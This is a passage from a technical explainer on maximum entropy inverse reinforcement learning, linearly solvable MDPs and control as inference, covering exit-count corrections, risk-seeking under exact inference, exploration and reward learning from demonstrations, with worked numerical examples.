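Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published version of this algorithm only approximates the expected visits when transitions are random, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In their experiments, an exact version recovered better rewards. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the 2008 model, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches it.

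### The control problem behind it

The derivation of maximum entropy IRL does not involve an agent who chooses actions at some cost, so it was unclear what kind of optimal behaviour, if any, the model described. Dvijotham and Todorov compared its path probabilities with those of an LMDP. Maximum entropy IRL makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(−total state cost), while an LMDP makes it proportional to the same exponential times the path's passive probability. The two agree when the passive dynamics are uniform, so they conclude that maximum entropy IRL inverts an LMDP with uniform passive dynamics and is a special case of OptQ. The backward pass in maximum entropy IRL is almost the same as Z iteration, which supports this conclusion.

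The formulas agree if "uniform" means that every path is equally likely under the passive dynamics. Giving each next state equal probability usually does not make every path equally likely.

In a small network, state A leads to B or C. B leads only to D, while C leads to E or F. D, E and F all lead to the goal. Every state costs 1 except the goal, which costs nothing. The three routes cost the same, so maximum entropy IRL assigns each a probability of 1/3.

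In an LMDP where the uncontrolled agent picks each exit with equal probability, D, E and F each have desirability e^−1. The desirability of B is e^−1 × e^−1 = e^−2. That of C is also e^−2, because it is e^−1 times the average of the desirabilities of E and F. The optimal policy therefore matches the passive dynamics at A and C, and the routes through D, E and F have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

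On the way back from the goal to A, the three-way choice comes first, and the same kind of LMDP gives each route 1/3.

Ziebart and colleagues want equally good routes to be equally likely. But Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, call equal thirds unrealistic for a network of the same shape. They prefer 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 because two of the routes share a road.

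### Correcting for the number of exits

Dvijotham and Todorov's 2012 chapter has the formula that reconciles the two models, although the chapter does not apply it to maximum entropy IRL. It describes an agent in a deterministic world who chooses action probabilities u, with a cost ℓ(x,a) for each action, and who minimises expected cost minus the entropy of u. The Bellman equation for this agent is

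$$z(x) = \sum_a \exp(-\ell(x,a))\,z(x'_a)$$

where x'_a is the state that action a leads to. The chapter shows that this is an LMDP with passive probabilities proportional to exp(−ℓ(x,a)) and state cost

$$q(x) = -\log\sum_a \exp(-\ell(x,a))$$

If every action in state x has the same cost c(x), the Bellman equation is the backward pass of maximum entropy IRL. The passive dynamics are then uniform over the n(x) exits, and the state cost becomes

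$$q(x) = c(x) - \log n(x)$$

So maximum entropy IRL with costs c is equivalent to an LMDP with uniform exits in which every state is cheaper by the logarithm of its number of exits. In the network, C has two exits and B has one, so the correction lowers the cost of C by log 2 = 0.69 relative to B. The desirability of C doubles, the agent goes to C two times in three, and each route gets 1/3. (The correction at A makes no difference, because every route passes through A.)

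Both models have the same z, so they also have the same value function and policy. This is why Dvijotham and Todorov could find that the two methods gave the same result on their grid world. Only the costs differ. On an open grid with diagonal moves, a cell in the middle has eight exits and a corner has three, so the two methods' estimates of how much worse the middle is than the corner differ by log 8 − log 3 = 0.98.

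In the inverse problem, the difference shifts the inferred costs. Suppose an observer records 300 trips through the network and assumes that D, E and F cost the same:

| Trips through D, E, F | Cost of C minus cost of B, maximum entropy IRL | Cost of C minus cost of B, LMDP with uniform exits |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 150, 75, 75 | 0.69 | 0 |

The inferred cost of C is 0.69 lower under the LMDP with uniform exits than under maximum entropy IRL, whatever the data. Both models reproduce the observed shares exactly, so we cannot tell from these trips which one is right.

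The two models can make different predictions when the network changes. Suppose each of the three routes gets 100 trips, and then the road from C to F closes. Maximum entropy IRL predicts that the two remaining routes will each get half of the trips. In the LMDP, an uncontrolled agent in C now always goes to E, and the inferred cost of C is still 0.69 lower than that of B. The LMDP therefore predicts that 1/3 of the trips will go through D, as before, and 2/3 through E.

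If every state has the same number of exits n, the correction is a constant log n per step. It cancels when all routes have the same number of steps, but otherwise it changes the estimated cost of each step. In the three-state example, A and B both have two exits, so maximum entropy IRL would estimate their costs as 1.69 and 1.70 instead of 1.00 and 1.01. Snoswell and colleagues show that maximum entropy IRL chooses the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the environment's dynamics, with no default policy. The result matches a version with a uniform default policy only when trajectories have equal length and, in a network like the one above, states also have the same number of actions.

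The correction also explains a warning in the 2008 paper. Ziebart and colleagues note that the partition function can be infinite even when every state has a negative reward. In the three-state example, the number of paths from A to the goal grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each extra step. If each step costs less than log 1.62 = 0.48, longer paths contribute more and more, so the partition function is infinite. In the equivalent LMDP with uniform exits, the state costs are below 0.48 − 0.69 = −0.21, so the agent can lower its total cost by wandering. Ziebart and colleagues add that the best-fitting weights always give a finite partition function if the demonstrators reached their goals, but an optimiser can still try weights that make it infinite during the search.

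### A taste for states with many exits

Under maximum entropy IRL, adding an exit to a state always makes the state more attractive. Suppose a state has one exit, with a future cost of 2. A second exit with the same future cost lowers the state's future cost to 2 − log 2 = 1.31, and even a second exit with a future cost of 10 lowers it slightly. In an LMDP whose passive dynamics are uniform over exits, a second exit with a future cost of 2 changes nothing, while one with a future cost of 10 raises the state's future cost to 2.69, because the agent incurs a control cost to avoid it.

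Economists know this property from the dynamic logit model, which has the same equations. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion*, call it a preference for flexibility and introduce a parameter that can weaken or reverse it.

Some demonstrators do prefer junctions with more exits. In the logit model, a driver who reaches a junction sees something about each exit that the data leave out, such as a queue or a green light, and takes the best one. More exits give the driver more chances of a pleasant surprise. If the surprises are independent and follow the distribution that the logit model assumes, n equally good exits are worth exactly log n. But a walker who knows the town and learns nothing new at junctions gains nothing from extra exits. If this walker tosses a coin to choose between B and C, maximum entropy IRL will infer that C is 0.69 worse than B, and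 will therefore wrongly attribute to the walker a dislike of the junction.

The effect adds up over long routes. If one route passes through ten junctions with three exits each and another through ten junctions with two, the two models differ by 10 × log 1.5 = 4.05 nats in how much worse one route is than the other.

Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, show how strong the effect can be even without costs. They removed a few links at random from a square grid and compared two random walks. When the walker picks a neighbour uniformly, a node that has lost one of its four links gets three quarters as many visits as an intact one. When all paths of the same length between the same endpoints are equally likely, as in maximum entropy IRL, a walker on a large enough grid ends up spending nearly all its time in the largest roughly circular region with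 no missing links. An observer who uses maximum entropy IRL therefore expects people with no preferences to gather in well-connected districts, and infers that people dislike those districts if they don't gather there.

Knies and colleagues estimated the strength of the taste from data. Their model adds a penalty of κ log n for entering a node with n exits, so κ = 0 corresponds to maximum entropy IRL and κ = 1 to an LMDP with uniform exits. From 1,832 GPS-recorded car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, they estimated κ = 0.20, with a standard error of 0.04. Adding a standard correction for overlapping routes raised the estimate to 0.62. Both estimates are well away from 0 and 1.

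The estimate depends on what else is in the model, however. As κ rose from 0 to 0.62, the estimated fixed cost of each road segment fell from 1.16 to 0.57, so the data only partly separate a dislike of junctions from a dislike of exits. Knies and colleagues also left out turn angles, which earlier studies of the same trips had included. (Near-duplicate options raise a similar problem, which comes up in the section on testing the demonstrator's fit.)

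The same method works for other demonstrators. The observer can add the logarithm of the number of exits as a cost feature and estimate its weight from the data, unless the other features already determine that logarithm. With a separate cost for every state, they do, so the observer has to decide on other grounds whether the demonstrator values extra exits.

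## Writing control as inference with optimality variables

LMDPs and maximum entropy IRL both make a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Levine's tutorial derives the same form from ordinary probability theory, using a graphical model. The model adds an invented event that stands for acting well, and the optimal policy is the probability of each action given that this event happens at every step.

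### The graphical model

A graphical model is a diagram of random variables, with arrows showing which variables affect the probabilities of which others. This one has a state s_t, an action a_t and an optimality variable O_t, which is 0 or 1, at each time step. Arrows run from the state and the action to the next state and to O_t. The next state follows the transition probabilities p(s'|s,a). The action follows a prior p(a|s), usually uniform, which ignores rewards. The reward enters only through

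$$p(O_t = 1\,|\,s_t,a_t) = \exp(r(s_t,a_t))$$

A step with reward 0 has O_t = 1 for certain, and a step with reward −1 has O_t = 1 with probability 0.37. (Rewards must not be positive, which a later section discusses. The temperature α, which divides the reward, is 1 here unless another value is given.)

The name "optimality variable" is a little misleading, because O_t can be 0 even when the agent took the best available action. O_t is easier to think of as a test that the agent passes or fails at random, with a lower chance of passing when the reward is lower. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the exponential form a modelling assumption chosen to reproduce entropy-regularised control.

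Suppose that the agent passes every test. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a path τ is then

$$p(\tau\,|\,O_{1:T}=1) \propto p(s_1)\prod_t p(a_t|s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\;\exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

If actions have certain outcomes and the prior is the same for every path, this is Ziebart and colleagues' softmax over whole routes.

### Backward messages and soft values

To get a policy from this distribution, we need the probability of passing all remaining tests from each state. Write β_t(s,a) for this probability after taking action a in state s, and β_t(s) for the probability before choosing an action. Both are *backward messages*, because one computes them from the last step to the first:

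$$\beta_t(s,a) = \exp(r(s,a))\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s'), \qquad \beta_t(s)=\sum_a p(a|s)\,\beta_t(s,a)$$

The first equation multiplies the chance of passing the present test by the chance of passing the later ones. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

$$\pi(a|s) = p(a|s)\,\frac{\beta_t(s,a)}{\beta_t(s)}$$

Tests that the agent has already passed do not matter here, because the future depends on the past only through the present state.

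In the three-state example, the agent can stay in A or move to B, and from B it can return to A or move to the goal. Each step has cost 1, so r = −1, and the prior gives each action probability 1/2. The messages are β(A) = 0.043 and β(B) = 0.192. In A, the message for staying is e^−1 × 0.043 = 0.016, and the message for moving to B is e^−1 × 0.192 = 0.071. The agent moves to B with probability 0.071/(0.016 + 0.071) = 0.82, as in the LMDP.

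Now define Q(s,a) = log β(s,a) and V(s) = log β(s). When each action has a certain outcome, the recursion becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a p(a|s)\exp(Q(s,a))$$

This is the Bellman equation with a soft maximum in place of the maximum, so Q and V are *soft value functions*. Levine leaves out the uniform prior, so V is the logarithm of an unweighted sum.

Leaving out the prior adds log n for each visit to a state with n actions. This is the same correction for exits as in the previous section, so choosing between maximum entropy IRL and an LMDP with uniform exits means choosing an action prior.

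### Removing the actions

An LMDP has no separate actions, so remove them from the diagram. What remains is a chain of states that moves by the passive dynamics p(x'|x), with a test in each state that the agent passes with probability exp(−q(x)). The backward message is

$$\beta_t(x) = \exp(-q(x))\sum_{x'}p(x'|x)\,\beta_{t+1}(x')$$

This is the linear Bellman equation, with β in place of z. The desirability of a state is therefore the probability that an uncontrolled agent starting there passes every test on its way to the goal. If 1,000 uncontrolled walks start in A, and each walk has a 37% chance of passing the test at each visit to A or B, about 43 reach the goal. About 82% of those moved to B on their first step. The optimal controlled dynamics are the uncontrolled dynamics conditioned on passing every test, so the optimal agent also moves from A to B with a probability of about 82%.

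Kappen, Gomez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, show why the survivors' behaviour minimises cost. Let u be any distribution over paths from x_0 that the passive dynamics allow, and let P* be the distribution over surviving paths. Then

$$\text{expected total cost of } u = KL(u\,\|\,P^*) - \log z(x_0)$$

The second term does not depend on u, and the first is zero only when u equals P*. For example, suppose an agent always takes the route A, B, G. This route has probability 0.78 among survivors, so the KL divergence is −log 0.78 = 0.25. Adding the optimal cost of 3.14 gives a total cost of 3.39.

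### Todorov's duality with smoothing

Engineers had solved this inference problem long before for *hidden Markov models*, in which a state changes unseen and an observer gets a noisy measurement of it at each step. *Smoothing* estimates the state at time t from the measurements before and after t. It combines a forward quantity, which summarises the measurements up to t, with a backward quantity, the probability of the later measurements given the state at t.

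Todorov (2008) proved in *General duality between optimal control and estimation* that an LMDP has the same equations as inference in a hidden Markov model. The hidden state follows the passive dynamics, and the measurement is 0 with probability exp(−q(x)), where a measurement of 0 corresponds to O_t = 1. If every measurement is 0, the backward message is proportional to the desirability, exp(−v(x)).

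Tassa, Erez and Todorov, in *Optimal Limit-Cycle Control recast as Bayesian Inference*, multiply the forward quantity by the desirability to get the probability that an optimal agent is in a given state at a given time. Two steps after leaving A, the forward quantities for A, B and G are 0.068, 0.034 and 0.034. Multiplying them by the desirabilities 0.043, 0.192 and 1 and rescaling gives 7%, 15% and 78%. The agent therefore reaches the goal in two steps 78% of the time, by the route A, B, G.

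Kalman's 1960 result paired the matrix of the quadratic cost-to-go with the covariance of the estimate, and it worked only for linear systems. Todorov argued that the right partner is the inverse covariance, because it is the curvature of a Gaussian's negative log density. This pairing extends to non-linear systems, but it requires the cost of control to be a KL divergence or, in continuous time, a quadratic cost that matches the noise. Todorov conjectured that control problems outside this class may have no counterpart in estimation.

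The duality allows approximate inference methods to solve control problems. Kappen and colleagues tested this on the task of piling blocks into a single tower, where a block could move only to a neighbouring place. With six places and four blocks, exact inference needed about 15,000 megabytes of memory, while an approximate method needed 2.9 megabytes. The approximate method's largest error was 0.97 over the whole plan, which is very poor, but only 0.13 for the first move.

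Tassa and colleagues applied the duality to walking, where each stride ends in the state it started in, so the chain of states forms a cycle. Their method found a gait for a simulated robot with 23 state dimensions. On a two-dimensional test problem, it took 0.3 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for solving the LMDP on a grid, although the grid solution covers every state and theirs covers only the states near the cycle.

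### Conditioning on good luck

In the examples so far, the agent decides where it goes next, but many real actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of −4, while a risky one gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The risky action has an expected reward of −9, so the agent should nearly always choose the safe one.

Exact inference gives the opposite answer. Imagine 10,000 agents who choose at random:

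- 5,000 take the safe action, and e^−4, or 1.8%, of them pass the test. That leaves 92.
- 5,000 take the risky action. The 500 who get lucky all pass, and hardly any of the other 4,500 do.

Of the 592 agents who pass, 500 took the risk, so the policy takes the risky action 85% of the time. The calculation is correct, but it selects for luck as well as good choices. Among the agents who took the risk and passed, 99.96% were lucky, but an agent who copies their choice will be lucky only 10% of the time.

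The recursion shows where this enters. With uncertain outcomes, the logarithm of the backward message is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log E_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\left[\exp(V(s'))\right]$$

The usual Bellman equation uses the average of V(s') here. The logarithm of the average of exp(V(s')) is never smaller than that average of V(s'), and one very good outcome can largely determine its value. The risky action gets a value of log(0.1 + 0.9e^−10) = −2.30 instead of its average, −9. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking, and Rawat calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference.

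Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the same selection effect in a common way of training AI systems, which is to collect many attempts and train the system to imitate the successful ones. Russo proves that exact imitation never lowers the chance of success. In the gamble, if success means passing the test, imitation raises the chance of passing from 5.9% under random choice to 8.7%. But it lowers the average reward from −6.5 to −8.2, because a small probability of an excellent result counts for more in the chance of passing than in the average.

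Russo also notes that the problem of luck disappears in a deterministic environment. Text generation is an example, because the choice of the next word fragment fully determines the resulting text.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

The remedy is to let inference change the agent's choices but not the world's. *Variational inference* approximates a distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Levine uses the family of path distributions that some policy π can actually produce:

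$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

The aim is to minimise the KL divergence from q(τ) to the distribution over successful paths. Both contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

$$E_q\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{p(a_t|s_t)}\right]$$

With a uniform prior, this is expected reward plus entropy, up to a constant for each step. Now work backwards. At the last step, the best policy is proportional to p(a|s)exp(r(s,a)), and the maximum is V(s) = log Σ p(a|s)exp(r(s,a)). At an earlier step, the agent chooses π to maximise the average of r(s,a) plus the expected V(s'), minus the penalty for departing from the prior. This has the same form as the last step, with r replaced by

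$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\left[V(s')\right]$$

The expectation is now outside the exponential. The rest of the recursion is as before, and for actions with certain outcomes the two versions are identical. For the gamble they are far apart:

| | Exact inference | Fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the safe action | −4 | −4 |
| Value of the risky action | −2.30 | −9 |
| Chance of taking the risk | 85% | 0.7% |
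| Average reward | −8.23 | −4.03 |

The improvement comes from fixing the dynamics, not from the approximation itself. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that a variational method that leaves the transition probabilities free still tilts them towards valuable states. The paper compares control as inference with *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to reduce surprise.

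The size of the error depends on how much the reward varies by chance, relative to the temperature. At α = 10, exact inference takes the risk 39% of the time and the fixed-dynamics version takes it 38% of the time. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for planning in general. It shows that planning is a distinct type of inference, with its own weights on the entropy terms, and that the types researchers had used for it are adequate only when the environment has little randomness.

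In inverse problems, the choice of recursion changes what an observer concludes about the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator takes the safe action 99.3% of the time, as the fixed-dynamics model predicts. An observer who uses exact inference and knows every payoff except the one for winning would conclude that this payoff is −7.1 instead of 0.

Fixing the dynamics does not remove the effects of entropy. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The first ends the task with a reward of 1, and the second gives no reward but returns the agent to the same choice with probability ρ. At ρ = 0 the soft policy takes the second action 27% of the time. By Tolpin's equation, this rises to 78% at ρ = 0.9, because the agent gains entropy from another choice each time it returns. This is a version of the preference for exits described in the previous section.

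Tolpin proposes to infer a whole policy instead of a path, giving each fixed policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. The worthless action then has probability 27% for any ρ. In the safe and risky example, this method gives 0.7%, the same as the fixed-dynamics version.

### When the optimism is correct

The exact recursion and the linear Bellman equation treat chance in the same way, but the linear equation is correct for an LMDP because the agent controls the transitions. In an LMDP, making an outcome with passive probability 0.1 certain has a control cost of −log 0.1 = 2.30, and the value of the gamble under exact inference is −2.30. An LMDP agent who faces the gamble can force the good outcome almost every time, so the forecast is accurate and the expected reward is close to 0 before subtracting the control cost.

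An agent with ordinary actions has no such power, and the model's forecast is wrong. In terms of Kappen and colleagues' formula, an LMDP agent can produce any path distribution that the passive dynamics allow, including that of the survivors. An agent who can only choose actions may be unable to produce the survivors' distribution, so the variational version computes the closest one that a policy can produce.

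Letting the walker unlock the park gate for 0.29 nats was an instance of this mistake. Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, use the example of wind on a moving vehicle. If the passive dynamics include the wind, the optimal solution changes the wind as well as the steering. Their method restricts what the agent can change, and solves the problem for a range of reward weights. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planning towards a goal, where conditioning on reaching the goal favours paths with unlikely but helpful transitions.

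An observer can sometimes check which case applies. If the demonstrator's outcomes after the same action match the known probabilities, the randomness comes from the environment, and the observer should not attribute it to the demonstrator's costs. If the outcomes are better than expected from those probabilities, the demonstrator has some influence over them or knows something the observer's model leaves out.

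### Uncertainty about the environment

The agent facing the gamble knew the odds. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) consider an agent that does not know which environment it is in. They argue that control as inference leaves out this uncertainty, although it is formulated in terms of posteriors.

Their example has N actions. The first gives a reward of 1, the second always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The agent thinks both possibilities for the second action are equally likely, and it will choose many times. It should try the second action once, because it would get at most 3 less than from the first action and might then get 1 more on every later choice.

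*Soft Q-learning*, an algorithm that follows from the graphical model, uses the average payoff of the second action, which is 0. With 100 actions, it tries that action about once in 270 choices at α = 1 and about once in 14,600 at α = 0.2. Until then, it may be missing a better action. Compared with an agent that knows the second action's true payoff, the best possible strategy has an expected total loss of 1.5, while the expected total loss of soft Q-learning grows at least in proportion to N.

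*Thompson sampling* picks a possible environment at random, according to the agent's beliefs, and does what is best in it. Its expected loss in the example is 2. O'Donoghue and colleagues also propose *K-learning*, a repair that stays closer to the graphical model. It averages the exponential of the unknown value over the agent's beliefs, which gives the second action a weight of (e^(2/α) + e^(−2/α))/2 against e^(1/α) for the first. At α = 0.2, K-learning picks the second action 43% of the time, and its expected loss is at most 2.2.

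This is the same logarithm of an average of exponentials that made the agent reckless with the gamble. When the payoff depends on luck, a good draw doesn't help predict the next one, so an optimistic agent keeps making the same mistake. Optimism is more useful when the payoff is unknown but fixed, because the agent learns it from one try and can use that knowledge from then on.

They also tested the algorithms on a grid called DeepSea, where the agent moves down one row at each step and finds a reward only if it goes right every time. Going right has a small penalty. Thompson sampling and K-learning worked on large grids, with both tables and neural networks, while soft Q-learning did not. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms based on the graphical model work very well when exploration is not the difficulty.

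Three years later, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, tried to save control as inference by changing the definition of optimality. O'Donoghue had also co-written the earlier critique. Under the new definition, a state and action are optimal if the best policy for the true environment would reach that state and take that action. The agent doesn't know the true environment, so the probability of optimality comes from its beliefs about the environment, with no exponentiated reward.

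The definition must include reaching the state. Suppose that a chain of states ends in a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and that each step has a tiny cost. The agent can leave at any point, so the best policy is to go all the way if the reward is 1 and to leave at once if it is −1. An agent that considers only the probability that going on is the best action in its current state goes on with probability one half every time. With 20 states, it needs about half a million attempts to reach the end, as does soft Q-learning. An agent that also takes into account how it got there goes on to the end after one step, because an optimal policy would pass the first state only if the reward were 1. It needs two attempts on average.

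Computing these probabilities exactly is intractable, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a concave maximisation problem called VAPOR. The solution adds a bonus for uncertain rewards and an entropy term, both with a separate temperature for each state and action. Each temperature falls to zero as the agent becomes certain about the corresponding reward. They prove that the expected loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version needed about half as many frames to reach the peak score of an otherwise identical agent, and about two thirds as many to reach the peak score of an agent with ordinary entropy regularisation.

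*EUBRL* (2025) adds a second yes/no variable to the optimality variable, for whether the agent is uncertain about a state and action. The more likely it is that the agent is uncertain, the more of its reward comes from exploring. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) applies optimality variables to choosing between options whose payoffs drift over time. Conditioning on future success makes the agent prefer options that might have improved, without a separate bonus for exploring. It also lets the agent assess each option separately, whereas the usual optimal solution depends on the state of all the options together.

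These results concern agents that are still learning, while OptV and maximum entropy IRL assume a demonstrator who has finished learning. Suppose a demonstrator has two options, a familiar one with reward 1 and an unknown one that turns out to have reward −2. They try the unknown option once and then take the familiar one 99 times. A softmax observer infers a reward difference of log 99 = 4.6, but the true difference is 3. After 999 familiar choices the estimate rises to 6.9, because the observer treats the single experiment as a mistake, and that mistake makes up a smaller share of the choices.

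## Learning the probability of optimality from demonstrations

In the graphical model, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of optimality, r(s,a) = log p(O_t = 1|s,a). To learn the reward, an observer must therefore estimate this probability for each state and action. Levine describes the data as sequences of states and actions with O_t = 1 at every step, because the observer treats everything the demonstrator did as optimal.

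The observer never sees the optimality variables O_t, so has to assume that they all equal 1 in the demonstrations. Without this assumption, the demonstrations would provide no information about the reward, because summing over both values of O_t leaves only the action prior and the dynamics, neither of which depends on the reward. The model also doesn't allow for a demonstrator with O_t = 0 at some steps, so it gives the steps of someone who was lost as much weight as an expert's. The next section deals with demonstrators of differing skill.

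### Which likelihood to maximise

One might try to maximise the joint probability of the path and the passes, p(τ, O_{1:T} = 1). This fails because rewards cannot be positive, so the joint probability is highest when every reward is 0 and every test is a certain pass. The useful quantity is the probability of the path given that the demonstrator passed:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau\,|\,O_{1:T}=1) = \log p(\tau) + \sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \log p_\theta(O_{1:T}=1)$$

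Here θ holds the unknown parameters of the reward, and p(τ) is the probability of the path when actions follow the prior. The last term is the log-probability that an agent who ignores rewards passes every test. It plays the role of the partition function:

$$p_\theta(O_{1:T}=1) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\exp\Big(\sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Differentiating the logarithm of this sum weights each path by its share of the sum, which is p(τ|O_{1:T} = 1). The gradient for one demonstration is therefore

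$$\sum_t \nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - E_{\tau'\sim p_\theta(\cdot|O_{1:T}=1)}\Big[\sum_t \nabla r_\theta(s'_t,a'_t)\Big]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this gradient is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones, as in maximum entropy IRL. The formula also works when the reward is a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that feature matching then no longer justifies the method, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

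The learning procedure is a loop:

1. Guess θ.
2. Solve for the soft policy under the current rewards, working backwards from the last step.
3. Run that policy forwards from the demonstrators' starting states to find how often it reaches each state and action, and compute the expected gradient of the reward.
4. Subtract this from the average over the demonstrations.
5. Move θ a small step in the resulting direction and go back to step 2, until the difference is close to zero.

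In the three-state example, suppose that each step in A or B has the same unknown reward r, and that demonstrators who start in A take 2.32 steps on average to reach the goal. If the observer starts with r = 0, the model predicts six steps, the average for an uncontrolled walk. The gradient is 2.32 − 6 = −3.68, and a step size of 0.25 moves r to −0.92. The model now predicts 2.37 steps. After about twenty more updates, r settles at −1.00, so the probability of passing a test is exp(−1.00) ≈ 0.37.

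### Where the contrast comes from

A classifier trained on only one class learns to always predict that class. The demonstrations contain no step with O_t = 0, so something other than negative examples has to prevent this.

The log-likelihood of a demonstration includes the term −log p(O_{1:T} = 1), where p(O_{1:T} = 1) is the probability that an uncontrolled walk passes every test. Raising the pass probability in the example makes the demonstrators' short walks more likely to pass, but it raises the chance for long walks by a larger factor. If every test were certain to be passed, all uncontrolled walks would survive, and they would take six steps on average. The demonstrators averaged 2.32 steps, so the observer concludes that the tests remove most long walks, and that steps are therefore costly, because the demonstrators could have made long walks but rarely did.

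Every possible path therefore acts as a negative example, weighted by its probability under the current rewards. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) find the same contrastive structure in the main methods for training energy-based models. These models make a configuration's probability proportional to the exponential of its negative energy. Here, a path's energy is its total cost.

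The weighting requires a sum over all paths. In *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) call estimating this sum the main computational challenge in large or continuous problems. One way around this is to train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the current policy's, and to improve the policy until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. The policy then supplies explicit negative examples. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses such a classifier without recovering a reward. Levine calls it roughly an adversarial version of OptV, since it learns the *advantage*, the value of an action minus the value of its state.

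### A lower bound that becomes an upper bound

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the exact likelihood describes a demonstrator who can influence chance. The variational method of the previous section, which holds the dynamics fixed, replaces log p(O_{1:T} = 1) with a lower bound B_θ, the soft value of the starting state under the real dynamics. But that term has a minus sign in the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the inequality reverses:

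$$\log p_\theta(\tau\,|\,O_{1:T}=1) \;\le\; \log p(\tau) + \sum_t r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - B_\theta$$

Levine describes learning with fixed dynamics as optimising the variational lower bound with respect to the reward parameters. B_θ is a lower bound on log p(O_{1:T} = 1), but the observer maximises an upper bound on the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Raising this upper bound does not guarantee that the likelihood rises. *No MCMC for me* (2020) describes the same reversal from lower to upper bound in training energy-based models, and reports that the bound was tight enough there to train good models.

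The bound is loose for the gamble of the previous section, where the safe action gives −4 and the risky one gives 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The exact value of log p(O = 1) is −2.83, while B is −4.69. A demonstration of the safe action has an exact probability of 15%, but using B instead gives 99.3%. A demonstration of the risky action giving 0 has an exact probability of 85%, but using B gives 5.4, which cannot be a probability.

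However, 99.3% is exactly how often a demonstrator with no influence over chance takes the safe action. So it is better to drop the idea of a bound and write down the likelihood of that demonstrator:

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) + \text{terms for the dynamics, which do not depend on } \theta$$

where π_θ is the soft policy with fixed dynamics. Gleave and Toyer show that, on average, this equals the expected total reward minus the soft value of the start, up to a constant. The observer is therefore maximising an exact likelihood after all, for a demonstrator who chooses actions and accepts whatever follows. This is maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues derived in 2010 by maximising only the entropy of the actions, given what the agent knows when it chooses them. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is nearly the same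 as the economists' dynamic logit model.

The two expressions agree only if outcomes in the data occur as often as the dynamics predict. Gleave and Toyer point out that this need not hold in a finite sample. Suppose that 7 of 1,000 demonstrators take the gamble and the observer wants to learn the payoff for winning, which is really 0. Maximizing the likelihood of the actions gives an estimate of 0.45. Matching the number of wins instead gives 4.05 if one of the seven wins. If none of them wins, which has a 48% chance, the estimate falls without limit. Replacing the observed wins with the 0.7 wins expected from seven attempts fixes this, because the estimate then doesn't depend on the demonstrators' luck.

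### Does the optimality variable add anything?

Levine points out that the variables O_t are optional. Attaching a factor exp(r(s,a)) directly to each state and action gives the *conditional random field* that Ziebart used, a model built from such factors instead of probabilities for each variable. The inference is identical because it always conditions on O_t = 1, so the factor for O_t = 0 is never used. Levine keeps the variables to make the derivations clearer.

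Demonstrations do not determine the probabilities of the optimality variables. In a task with a fixed number of steps, multiplying every pass probability p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) by the same number changes p(τ, O_{1:T} = 1) and p(O_{1:T} = 1) by the same factor, which cancels in p(τ | O_{1:T} = 1). We therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations whether a typical step passes 90% of the time or 9%, and O_t = 1 is not a real event that we could observe instead.

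Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE), give the variable a meaning. In their framework it marks an event in the world, such as a block lying on its target, and the reward is the logarithm of the event's probability. The designer then chooses what to condition on. The ALL query asks for the event at every step, which is the usual model. The AT query asks for it at one particular step, and the ANY query asks for it at least once. For ANY, the backward message becomes

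$$\beta_t(s,a) = p(O_t=1|s,a) + p(O_t=0|s,a)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s')$$

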